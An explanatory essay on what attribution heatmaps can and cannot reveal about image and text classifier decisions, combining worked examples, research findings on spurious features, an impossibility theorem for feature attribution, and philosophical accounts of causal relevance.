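# Explaining Which Property of an Input Caused an AI Decision

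## What does a heatmap show about an AI decision?

A classifier is an AI model that sorts inputs into categories. Given a photograph, it returns a score for each category, such as 0.9 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "husky", and its decision is the category with the highest score. The model receives the photograph as a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for the brightness of its red, green and blue. It computes the scores by passing these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, which training on labelled examples has tuned until the scores are mostly right. The output contains only the scores, with no reason for the decision.

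People who want a reason for an AI decision often get a heatmap, or saliency map, which is laid over the input and marks how much each part mattered to the output. An attribution method calculates a score for each part. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) explains that researchers usually draw these scores as colours on top of an image because images have a spatial layout. The practice is more than a decade old and still routine, and *TuringPAI* (2026), a paper on driving models, calls such maps a standard tool. Attribution methods can also score the words given to a language model, and Sun (2026) compares this with other kinds of explanation in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

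A region is a part of the input defined by its position, such as a patch of pixels or a span of words. A property is a characteristic of the input or part of it, such as being red, round, striped or polite. One region has many properties at once, so a heatmap that highlights a region doesn't show which property caused the decision. If it highlights a stop sign, the model may have responded to the sign being red, eight-sided, shiny or covered in white letters, or to two of these together. Identifying the cause raises philosophical questions about what makes one property a cause when others came along with it, how specific the named property should be, and what the decision is being compared with. It also raises the practical question of whether current methods can identify the property in images, in text and inside the model.

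### Three scores for one small image

Take an image of four pixels, two above and two below. The upper two show a tomato, the lower two grass. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tomato's left pixel has a red value of 0.5 and its right pixel a red value of 0.25. The grass has no red in it. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "tomato" as

F = min(1, 2a + b)

where a is the red value at the upper left and b the red value at the upper right. The score climbs with redness until it hits a ceiling of 1. For this image 2a + b comes to 1.25, so the score sits at the ceiling. No real network is this simple, but here a reader can check every number by hand.

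The gradient is the rate at which the score moves when one input value moves a little. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a heatmap. For each pixel p they took the gradient in each colour channel c, dropped the sign and kept the largest:

G(p) = max over c of |∂F/∂x(p,c)|

A high value on the map marks a pixel where a small change would move the output a lot. The map for the tomato is blank. A small change to either red value leaves 2a + b above 1 and the score unchanged, so every gradient is 0, even though the classifier uses only redness. Halving the image's brightness lowers 2a + b to 0.625, and the gradients become 2 at the left pixel and 1 at the right. The gradient measures sensitivity at one exact image, and it can be 0 even for the pixels that produced the score. Because the map omits the gradient's sign, it also doesn't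 show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

Occlusion is cruder and easier to grasp: cover a patch and see how far the score falls. For a region R,

O(R) = F(x) − F(x with R covered)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability the model gave the correct category at each position, to test whether it was using the object or only its surroundings. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the model's answer became "tennis ball".

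A black patch over the tomato's left pixel lowers the score by 0.75, to 0.25. A black patch over the right pixel leaves the score unchanged at 2 × 0.5 = 1, because the left pixel is enough by itself. The result also depends on the patch's colour, because an occlusion score always compares the image with one particular replacement. Mid-grey has a red value of 0.5, the same as the left pixel, so a grey patch there would not change the score.

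Real networks add a further difficulty. A score may fall simply because the network never met such a mangled picture in training. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found that no test they could think of separated this effect from a fault in the model or in the attribution method, so they began from requirements that any method ought to meet. One of these is that if an input differs from a blank baseline in a single feature, and the output differs too, that feature must get a score other than zero. The plain gradient fails this wherever the score has gone flat. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, fades the baseline x′ (for images, usually all black) into the real image x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

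IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here i is one input value and α runs from 0, the black image, to 1, the full image. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. As the tomato brightens from black, its score rises for the first 80 per cent of the path and then stays at 1. The left pixel gets 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the right pixel gets 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2.

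| Pixel | Gradient | Occlusion (black patch) | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left (tomato) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Upper right (tomato) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lower left (grass) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right (grass) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in the last column add up to 1, the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to this difference, a property called completeness, so each score can be read as a share of it. These shares are relative to the chosen baseline. The formula for each score includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline a pure black pixel always scores zero, even if black pixels affect the classifier's decision.

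Three other methods are widely used. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), greys out random sets of patches, records the model's scores, and fits a weighted sum to them, which gives each patch a weight. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the Shapley value from game theory. It scores each part of the input by the average change in the model's output when that part is added to the possible groups of other parts. *Grad-CAM* (2016) draws a coarse map of the important regions from the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which still keeps a rough layout of the image.

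These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley rule splits it evenly. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". A viewer who sees only the colours cannot tell which definition of importance produced them. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of newer image models, found the same problem on a larger scale, with methods whose outputs all look like heatmaps not necessarily explaining the same thing.

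### Where, which and how

Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both highlight the tomato and leave the grass dark. Their heatmaps show *where* the information was, but not *which* property of the tomato mattered (its redness, roundness or shine) or *how* the score depends on that property. In this case, the score climbs twice as steeply on the left as on the right, and stops climbing at 1. A bright patch on a picture makes it easy to confuse these three questions, and people often do.

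The calculation behind the heatmap includes colour, since each pixel has a separate gradient for red, green and blue. This information is lost when the map is drawn. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three numbers and Sundararajan and colleagues combine them, so both methods leave one number per pixel. Keeping the channels separate would reveal the role of colour in the tomato example, because that classifier happens to use a raw red value. It would help little with shape or texture, which have no channel of their own and depend on the relationships among many pixels.

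Several of the people who build these methods acknowledge this limitation. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis largely about improving heatmaps, concludes that they show where a model looks but not what it perceives there. Sundararajan and colleagues say that they have not addressed interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network". Ribeiro and colleagues note that their own method, which lists present and absent patches, cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the sepia covers the whole image. *GANterfactual*, a paper on explaining medical images to lay people, observes that a map of important areas leaves users to work out why those areas were important, and that this is hardest when the relevant difference is in texture.

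*TuringPAI* applied Integrated Gradients to the routes that two driving models had planned. One model's heatmap showed stronger activity around a road user at the front left than the other's did. The paper says only that this "may indicate an additional visual cue". The map does not show whether that cue was the person's outline, their movement, their clothing or a patch of contrast against the road.

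### What heatmaps catch

A heatmap is still useful when people only need to know which part of the input mattered, especially when that part is absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94 per cent accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", a reliance that the accuracy figure could not have revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

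The review *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes comparable cases in medicine, where saliency maps showed that some models for COVID-19 chest X-rays used parts of the image outside the lungs. These included the marker for a portable machine, which tends to be used for sicker patients. The review concludes that the maps are better at showing that a model focused on the wrong thing than at explaining a decision, which seems about right. The maps can also expose engineering faults. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in one molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design.

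In the best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it answered "wolf" when there was snow and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like. The explanation for one husky misclassified as a wolf highlighted the background, and most of the graduate students who saw such explanations worked out what was wrong with the classifier.

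Even in this example, the heatmap doesn't show which property of the highlighted region caused the decision. The researchers describe the trigger as snow "or light background at the bottom". The highlighted snow is white, bright and smooth, and the classifier could be relying on any of these properties. A classifier that relies on brightness would presumably also call a husky on pale sand a wolf, while one that relies on the texture of snow might not. This difference matters to anyone who has to predict the next mistake, but an engineer who only wants to repair the training set can ignore it and collect photos of wolves without snow.

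### Interventions and faithful explanations

The direct way to find out which property caused a decision is to change that property, hold the other relevant ones fixed, and see whether the output changes. Occlusion does intervene on the image, but it changes everything in the patch at once. A black square over a tomato removes its redness, roundness and shine together, so the drop in the score can't be attributed to any one of them. Testing redness would require turning the tomato green while keeping its shape, texture and brightness the same.

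Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained a detector to tell genuine product-review photographs from AI-made ones. It scored 0.9999 on a measure where 1 is perfect. However, the genuine photographs were WebP files and the fakes were JPEGs. When the researchers re-encoded the fakes as WebP, changing the compression but not the scenes, the score fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors moved by at most 0.07 on the same re-encoded images, so the drop was not simply due to damaged pictures. Much of the detector's apparent skill at spotting fakes came from recognizing file formats. Re-encoding the images revealed this, but a heatmap could not, because compression leaves traces across the whole image rather than in a particular region.

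The same team ran their own causal test of heatmaps. A map passes if deleting what it highlights lowers the score more than deleting what a random map highlights. No map passed on an earlier version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited pictures real. On the version the team finally chose, 12 of 17 maps passed for edited pictures and 8 of 17 for wholly generated ones. The team cautions that passing does not yet prove that an explanation is faithful.

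An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it. An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Fel points out that if a model recognises cats by the grass around them, a heatmap that highlights the grass is faithful but looks wrong. Highlighting the cat instead would look right but mislead people about how the model made its decision.

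An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but none of the highlights would accurately explain the model's decisions. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a review of AI for heart-rhythm disorders in children, warns of a more realistic risk, that doctors may accept a wrong classification because the graphic is appealing.

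Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies the model. They propose evaluating how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They also note that the faithfulness of heatmaps usually depends on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. The tomato example violates this assumption, because its right pixel matters only when the left one is dim. Even a heatmap that marks every region correctly can fail to show which property caused the decision, and models that rely on different properties can have the same heatmap.

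## Can models that rely on different properties have the same heatmap?

Two models can rely on different properties and still have the same heatmap. For example, suppose the left half of a picture shows a red disc on a white background and the right half is plain white. Four models each output 1 or 0, depending only on the left half. Model A outputs 1 if the shape there is red, model B if it is round, model C if it is both red and round, and model D if it is red, round, or both. All four output 1 for this picture.

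Covering the left half with a white patch removes the disc, and every model's output drops from 1 to 0. Covering the right half changes nothing. An occlusion heatmap therefore gives the left half a score of 1 and the right half 0 for every model.

LIME and SHAP would do no better if they treated each half as one patch. Two patches can be covered or visible in only four combinations, and every model outputs 1 for the two combinations that show the disc and 0 for the two that hide it. Each method therefore has to return the same scores for every model.

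Changing the disc, instead of covering it, separates the models:

| Model outputs 1 if the shape is | Red disc (original) | Left half covered | Recoloured (blue disc) | Reshaped (red square) | Both (blue square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: round | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: red and round | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: red or round | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No two rows are the same. The differences all come from the blue disc and the red square, which each change one property and keep the other. The blue square changes both, and its column is identical to the one for covering the disc. Someone with only the heatmap could not predict a model's output for a blue disc, since two of the four models output 1 and two output 0.

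Smaller patches would help a little. A white patch over part of the disc's rim leaves a shape that is still red but no longer round, so the outputs of models B and C drop to 0 while those of A and D stay at 1. Only the heatmaps for B and C would highlight the rim. But B and C would still have the same heatmap, as would A and D, even though the models in each pair give different answers for a blue disc.

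### Real classifiers with matching heatmaps

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) compared the heatmaps of two face classifiers, one for "pointy nose" and one for "big nose". The heatmaps were made with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient. With all three methods, both classifiers' heatmaps highlighted the same area around the nose, and the researchers could not tell them apart. Yet when the researchers edited faces to lower the "pointy nose" score, the "big nose" score rose by about 0.86 points for every point the other lost. They compared the heatmaps by eye and for only one example, but that is enough to show that two trained classifiers can respond in opposite ways to the same change and still have heatmaps that look the same.

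A similar problem arises with a single classifier. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) examines a photograph that a model correctly labelled as a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The heatmap marked the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but the paper notes that this does not show whether the model relied on their colour, their shape, or both. Heatmaps for other birds added little information, because they nearly always marked the head or upper body, whatever the species. In another example, a model estimated the ages of three people, and all three heatmaps marked the eyes. The paper's method, concept relevance propagation, splits a heatmap into separate maps for units inside the network. It linked the youngest estimate to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest partly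 to heavy wrinkles.

Doctors face the same ambiguity with heatmaps of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The T-wave is the bump that appears as the heart's main chambers recover after a beat. According to *Signal or noise?*, a study of these heatmaps, a highlighted T-wave could mean that the model used the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval. The QT interval starts well before the T-wave and finishes at its end, so the highlight could reflect a property of a much longer stretch of the recording.

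Nobody had independently established which property mattered in the woodpecker or electrocardiogram examples. That property is known in an example from *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020), which trained a network on coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour throughout the training set. The network classified every training image correctly, but only 23 per cent of test images in which colour no longer matched the digit, because it had learned mostly to recognise colours. When it labelled a zero as a nine because the zero had the nines' colour, the heatmap marked the strokes of the zero. A viewer would see that the network had focused on the digit, as it should, but could not tell from the heatmap that the digit's colour had caused the error.

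### Giving each property its own score

One remedy is to make each property a separate input. Stammer and colleagues did this for computer-generated scenes of cubes, cylinders and other objects. One network converted each scene into a table of every object's properties, such as shape, size, material and colour. Another network classified the scene from the table, and Integrated Gradients scored each entry. If every large cube in the training set had been grey, these scores could reveal that the model relied on "grey" as well as "cube", whereas a heatmap would only have marked the cube. However, this approach only explains models built this way, and only in terms of the properties in the table.

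Even a score for each property may not distinguish a model that needs both properties from one that needs either. Suppose that the four models described at the start received "red" and "round" as two separate inputs. SHAP scores each input by the average change in output when it is added to the others. Model A would score 1 for red and 0 for round, and model B would score the reverse. Model C needs both properties, so adding redness raises its output only if the shape is already round. Model D needs either one, so adding redness raises its output only if the shape is not yet round. The average change is ½ in both cases, so C and D each score ½ for red and ½ for round.

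Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, studied this problem on small artificial tasks built from the logical rules AND, OR and XOR (exactly one). They wrote the rules themselves, so they knew which inputs each answer required. They also included irrelevant inputs and checked whether any necessary input scored lower than these. In earlier work on the same kind of task, they had found that every attribution method they analysed missed necessary information in some situations. In the 2025 paper, they argue that reducing interactions between inputs to one score per input loses important information, and they found that scores for pairs of inputs helped to tell the rules apart. Few published heatmaps include such scores, which are hard to draw on a picture because a pair of pixels has no single location.

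### The impossibility theorem

A score can mislead even when the model has only one input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a large family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. In the paper, a "feature" is one entry in the model's input, such as a loan applicant's income or a pixel's value. The theorems concern what a feature's score indicates about how the output would change if that feature changed.

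Two requirements define the family, completeness and linearity. Completeness, as with Integrated Gradients, means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline:

Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here Φⱼ is the score of feature j, p is the number of features, and E[f(X)] is the model's average output over the baseline examples X. The baseline can be a single example, such as a black image, or a whole training set. Linearity applies to models that add up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). In such a model, feature j must get the same score as it would if fⱼ were the whole model.

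Suppose two models, f and g, each have one feature, whose baseline value is 0 and actual value is 1. The first is f(x) = x, which outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so by completeness the feature's score is 1. The second, g, also starts at 0, but it rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. The feature's score is therefore 1 for g too. But if x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 while g falls to 0.9. A loan applicant who saw a score of 1 for income could not tell from that alone whether earning more would help or hurt.

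Models that behave identically near the actual input can also get different scores. If g began at −4 instead of 0 but kept the same path from x = 0.5 onwards, its score would rise to 5. This is because the score depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the case the user cares about.

The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. A black baseline image meets this condition for any pixel that is not nearly black. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and for them the scores do reveal how the output depends on each feature.

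Under these assumptions, the researchers show that for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour near the input and that number as its score. In particular, a model whose output rises with the feature can have the same score as one whose output falls. Now imagine a user who has to decide between "rising" and "falling" from the score alone. Because the two models have the same score, the user answers "falling" with the same probability, q, for both. The user is then right with probability 1 − q about the rising model and q about the falling one. These add up to 1, which is also what someone would achieve by tossing a coin. The theorem expresses this as

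specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the lowest chances of a right answer among all rising models and among all falling models.

This is a worst case, and training might never produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied other models. They proved that for one very simple family of curves, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time on average. They also ran experiments with ordinary networks trained on five datasets of tables, covering subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They found the true answers by changing one feature at a time, usually by up to 10 per cent of its range, and recording the output. Then they checked whether the scores could have predicted which direction of change would raise the output and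 whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they do not show that heatmaps are equally bad at marking large regions.

The gradient reliably predicts only the effect of a sufficiently small change. In the example above, it is 1 for f and −1 for g, so it distinguishes them. For larger changes, the researchers recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of cases where a model is sensitive to a group of ten pixels, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with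 the number of features.

The theorem is about how a model depends on its input features, not on properties that share a region. The disc's redness and roundness are not separate inputs, because both are patterns in the same pixels. The four-model example is therefore independent of the theorem. Even with a perfect description of how the output depends on every pixel, someone would still have to work out which property those pixels make up.

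### Colour channels, more heatmaps and edited pictures

Separate scores for each colour channel would keep information that ordinary heatmaps discard, but they would distinguish only some of the models. Setting the red value of the disc's pixels to 0 turns the disc black, which switches off models A and C but not B and D. This doesn't separate A from C, or B from D. Removing a colour can also remove a shape, because a shape is visible only when its colour differs from its surroundings. On a black background, the same change would make the disc disappear, and all four outputs would drop to 0.

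In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested channel scores on trained networks. They stored photographs of animals and vehicles as hue, lightness and saturation, and trained some models on a set in which they had darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. These models relied on lightness. Their performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, when lightness no longer went with the category. They trained other models on photographs in which lightness gave no clue to the category. For four of the five attribution methods, the share of importance given to the lightness channel depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, and barely on whether the model had learned to use lightness. With the fifth method, Deconvolution, lightness scores responded to darkening and brightening only in the models that had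 learned to use lightness.

Comparing heatmaps of blue discs and red squares would distinguish the four models, because a model that outputs 0 with or without the shape has a blank heatmap. But the table shows that the outputs for those pictures are already enough to identify what each model relies on. If every picture contained a red disc, more heatmaps would not help. The coloured digits have the same problem, since each digit always came in the same colour in the training set.

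Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reached a related conclusion mathematically for data in tables. They start with all models of a given type that make the known prediction, and keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this reduces the number of possible patterns of predictions on other inputs. By this standard, SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients are uninformative about smooth functions in general. Both become informative if the user knows that the model is simple, for example that the tree is shallow or that the function has no steep slopes or sharp bends. They show that these results also hold for any finite number of explanations. They accept that uninformative explanations may still be good enough for exploring data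 or finding bugs, where a misleading hint does little harm.

Comparing heatmaps before and after an edit is more promising. Recolouring the disc blanks the heatmap for model A and leaves the one for model B unchanged. Here too, though, the change in output is enough to tell the models apart. Heatmaps can occasionally add information when the output is at its maximum. In the tomato example, lowering the left pixel's red value from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the score at 1, but the Integrated Gradients values shift slightly, from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.76 and 0.24. With real networks, it is hard to know whether a change in the heatmap comes from the model or just from the picture.

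Clark and colleagues tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some models with a see-through watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, some with it on half of each, and some with no watermarks. They then made heatmaps of the same test photographs with and without the watermark. Adding the watermark roughly doubled the importance of the area it covered, however they had trained the model. It stood out even in heatmaps for models trained without watermarks, and a simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no model, produced similar pictures. They also compared the models trained with the watermark mostly on dogs with those trained with it equally on both animals. The kind of training explained only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in the watermark's importance, while whether the watermark was present explained 61 to 70 per cent.

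The experiment used one kind of network and the standard settings for each method. It also ignored the sign of each score, which might have helped to separate the models. And a model trained with watermarks equally common on both animals may still make some use of them, for instance by subtracting the watermark to see the animal more clearly. Still, the heatmaps hardly distinguished a model's response to a watermark that gives away the answer from its response to one that merely gets in the way. The models' performance did distinguish the two cases. On the same measure as before, models trained with the watermark mostly on dogs scored 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when it was equally common on both animals. Those trained with equally common watermarks scored 0.89 on both.

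## What makes one property of a thing, rather than another, the cause?

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The note has a pitch, a loudness and, if she is singing words, a meaning, but the glass shatters because of the pitch and loudness, not the meaning. Ernest Sosa gives a similar example in *Mind-Body Interaction and Supervenient Causation* (1984), where a loud gunshot kills someone but its loudness does not cause the death. In both cases one event has many properties, just as one region of a picture does, and it has its effect because of only some of them. Philosophers call these the causally relevant properties.

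Which properties are relevant depends on which aspect of the effect is being explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes a square paperweight dropped into soft clay. Its shape explains the outline of the dent and its mass explains the depth, but its colour explains neither. Similarly, a classifier might label an image "wolf" because of the animal's ears, but give it a score of 0.9 instead of 0.8 because of the lighting.

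Dretske and Sosa were writing about minds. If a belief is a state of the brain, its physical properties seem to be enough to move the body, and what the belief is about may matter no more than the soprano's words. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske describing this as the prevailing view among materialists. His own answer relied on a distinction that Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates with a thermostat. A drop in temperature triggers the heater, but it triggers the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody wired the thermostat that way. Dretske called the wiring a structuring cause, and he thought that beliefs explain behaviour through the learning that gave them their influence. Ludwig objects that a person who had existed for only five minutes could still act for reasons, despite having no history of learning.

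The same distinction applies to a classifier. A photograph triggers the output, while training is the reason the model responds to photographs as it does. Someone who knew nothing about the wolf-and-husky classifier's training photographs could copy its weights, and the copy would respond to the same property of the background. Knowing the training history can suggest what that property is, but it doesn't establish which property triggered the output.

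### Would it have happened anyway?

The simplest way to test whether a property caused an effect is to ask whether the effect would have occurred without it. If a soprano's high note breaks a glass, the same note sung to different words would also have broken it, but a much lower note would not. Similarly, someone killed by a loud gunshot would still have died if a silencer had made the shot quiet.

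This test fails when two properties are each enough to produce the output, as in the model that outputs 1 for any shape that is red or round. A red disc would still get a 1 if only its colour or only its shape changed. So neither redness nor roundness counts as a cause under this test, even though a blue square, which has neither property, gets a 0.

Philosophers have long struggled with a related problem about backup causes. In an example from *Mental causation by causal modelling*, an apprentice shoots a victim, and an expert would have fired if the apprentice had not. The victim would have died either way, so by the simple test the apprentice did not cause the death. One repair is to hold fixed the fact that the expert did not fire. Then the victim lives if the apprentice doesn't shoot.

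The same repair does not help with the red disc. It would hold fixed the fact that the disc is round, and as long as the disc is round, its colour makes no difference. Colour would matter only if someone first made the disc square. A theory of causation must either allow such changes or rule them out.

### Woodward's account of intervention

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) does allow for them. His account starts from a list of variables, such as colour, shape and output. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to that list, if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable on the list stays at some fixed value, not necessarily its actual one. If the shape stays square, changing the colour from red to blue changes the output of the red-or-round model. If the colour stays blue, changing the shape from round to square also changes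 the output. Both properties therefore count as causes.

Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, works through a similar case with neurons. Whenever neuron A fires, it sets off B and C, and either of these is enough to make D fire. Someone who only watched the neurons would find that

p(D | B and C) = p(D | B) = p(D | C) = 1

Once the observer knows that B fired, learning that C fired doesn't help predict whether D fires, and vice versa. Standard theories that define causes by their effect on probabilities therefore count neither neuron as a cause of D. But an experimenter who silenced C and switched B on and off would see D switch on and off with B.

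These results concern what the output depends on in general. It is harder to say what caused the output for this particular disc. Weslake notes in *Exclusion Excluded* (2024) that philosophers still disagree about how to define the cause of a single event. Under the definition he uses, which holds the other variables at their actual values, neither colour nor shape caused this output. Definitions that let the other variables take different values can count both as causes.

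Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded answer in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on that cause. In the red-or-round model, the shape has to change before the colour matters, so k is 1 and redness has a responsibility of ½. So does roundness. In a model that needs a shape to be both red and round, changing either property is enough to change the output, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. SHAP gave ½ to each property in both models, so this measure separates two models that SHAP could not.

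All of this depends on what counts as an intervention. An experimenter who recolours the disc is changing some variable I (the edit) in order to change X (the colour) and see what happens to Y (the output). Woodward sets four conditions:

1. I causes X. The edit has to change the colour.
2. I overrides the other causes of X. After the edit, the colour no longer depends on the paint or the lighting.
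3. I affects Y only through X. The edit must not also blur the disc's rim or save the picture in a new file format, since the model may respond to those changes instead.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that works by a different route. Someone who recoloured only the large discs could not tell an effect of colour from an effect of size.

Covering the disc with a white patch doesn't meet the third condition for testing colour, because the patch also removes the shape. The conditions are defined in terms of causes, so they can't explain causation to someone who has no concept of it, as Woodward accepts. This circularity does little harm in practice, because people already know enough about how editing software works to use it to study a model.

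### The exclusion argument

Suppose a recoloured disc meets all four conditions and the output changes. It seems to follow that redness was a cause. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which he aimed at mental properties, casts doubt on this. Suppose a boy bangs his shin, feels pain and runs to his mother. The state of his brain seems to be enough to make his legs move, so it is unclear what the pain adds. The same reasoning applies to an image model:

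| Step | The boy's pain | The disc's redness |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so the state of his brain is enough to move his legs | The pixel values are enough to fix the output |
| Distinctness | Pain depends on the state of the brain but is not identical to it | Redness depends on the pixel values but is not identical to them |
| No overdetermination | His movements do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes | The output does not routinely have two separate sufficient causes |
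| Conclusion | Pain does not move his legs | Redness does not produce the output |

"Depends on" here means that one thing cannot change unless the other does, which philosophers call supervenience. A disc cannot stop being red unless some of its pixel values change, although those values can change while the disc stays red. When a mental property depends on a physical one in this way, Kim saw only one causal process, from the physical cause to the physical effect, and called the mental property's supposed contribution "totally mysterious".

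Completeness is easier to defend for a classifier than for a brain. Philosophers dispute whether physics leaves gaps for something else to fill, but anyone can check that a classifier returns the same scores for the same pixels. If a model has a random element, the pixels fix the probabilities instead. The argument also applies to every other property that depends on the pixels, such as being striped or furry. If it is sound, "because it was red" is never a true explanation. The true explanation for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, would be a list of its 150,528 pixel values.

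One way to defend redness as a cause is to identify it with the whole range of pixel patterns that count as red. But the particular pattern in this picture was enough to produce the output without the rest of the range, so a similar puzzle arises about whether the range is a cause. Another way is to deny that redness and the pixel values are competing causes. When two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment, their bullets travel separately, and it would be a strange coincidence if this happened at every murder. Redness and the pixel values are not separate in that way, so it would be no coincidence if both caused the same output. Kim drew the opposite conclusion from this lack of separation. He would say that redness contributes nothing because it has no route of its own to the output.

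It is also unclear where the argument stops. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether it would make all causation above the level of fundamental physics an illusion. Pixel values are well above that level. A computer stores each one as electric charge, and many slightly different amounts of charge stand for the same value. The value therefore depends on the charge much as redness depends on the pixel values, so if the argument rules out redness as a cause, it should rule out pixel values too.

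### Explaining a decision with pixels

A better case for explaining decisions in terms of pixels doesn't require excluding anything else. Pixels are what the model receives, an experimenter can set each one separately, and nobody has to guess in advance which properties might matter. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is sufficient for the model's classification when a background colour replaces all the others. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be sufficient. In the tomato example, the upper left pixel is such a set, because the score is still 1 when the other three pixels are black. Larger images need approximations, since an image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible sets.

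In *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), Chockler and Halpern relate this approach to Halpern's general definition of explanation, which requires both necessity and sufficiency. The definition also lets users restrict which possibilities they consider. They argue that it can explain absences, as when a model labels a scan "no tumour", which other approaches have found difficult.

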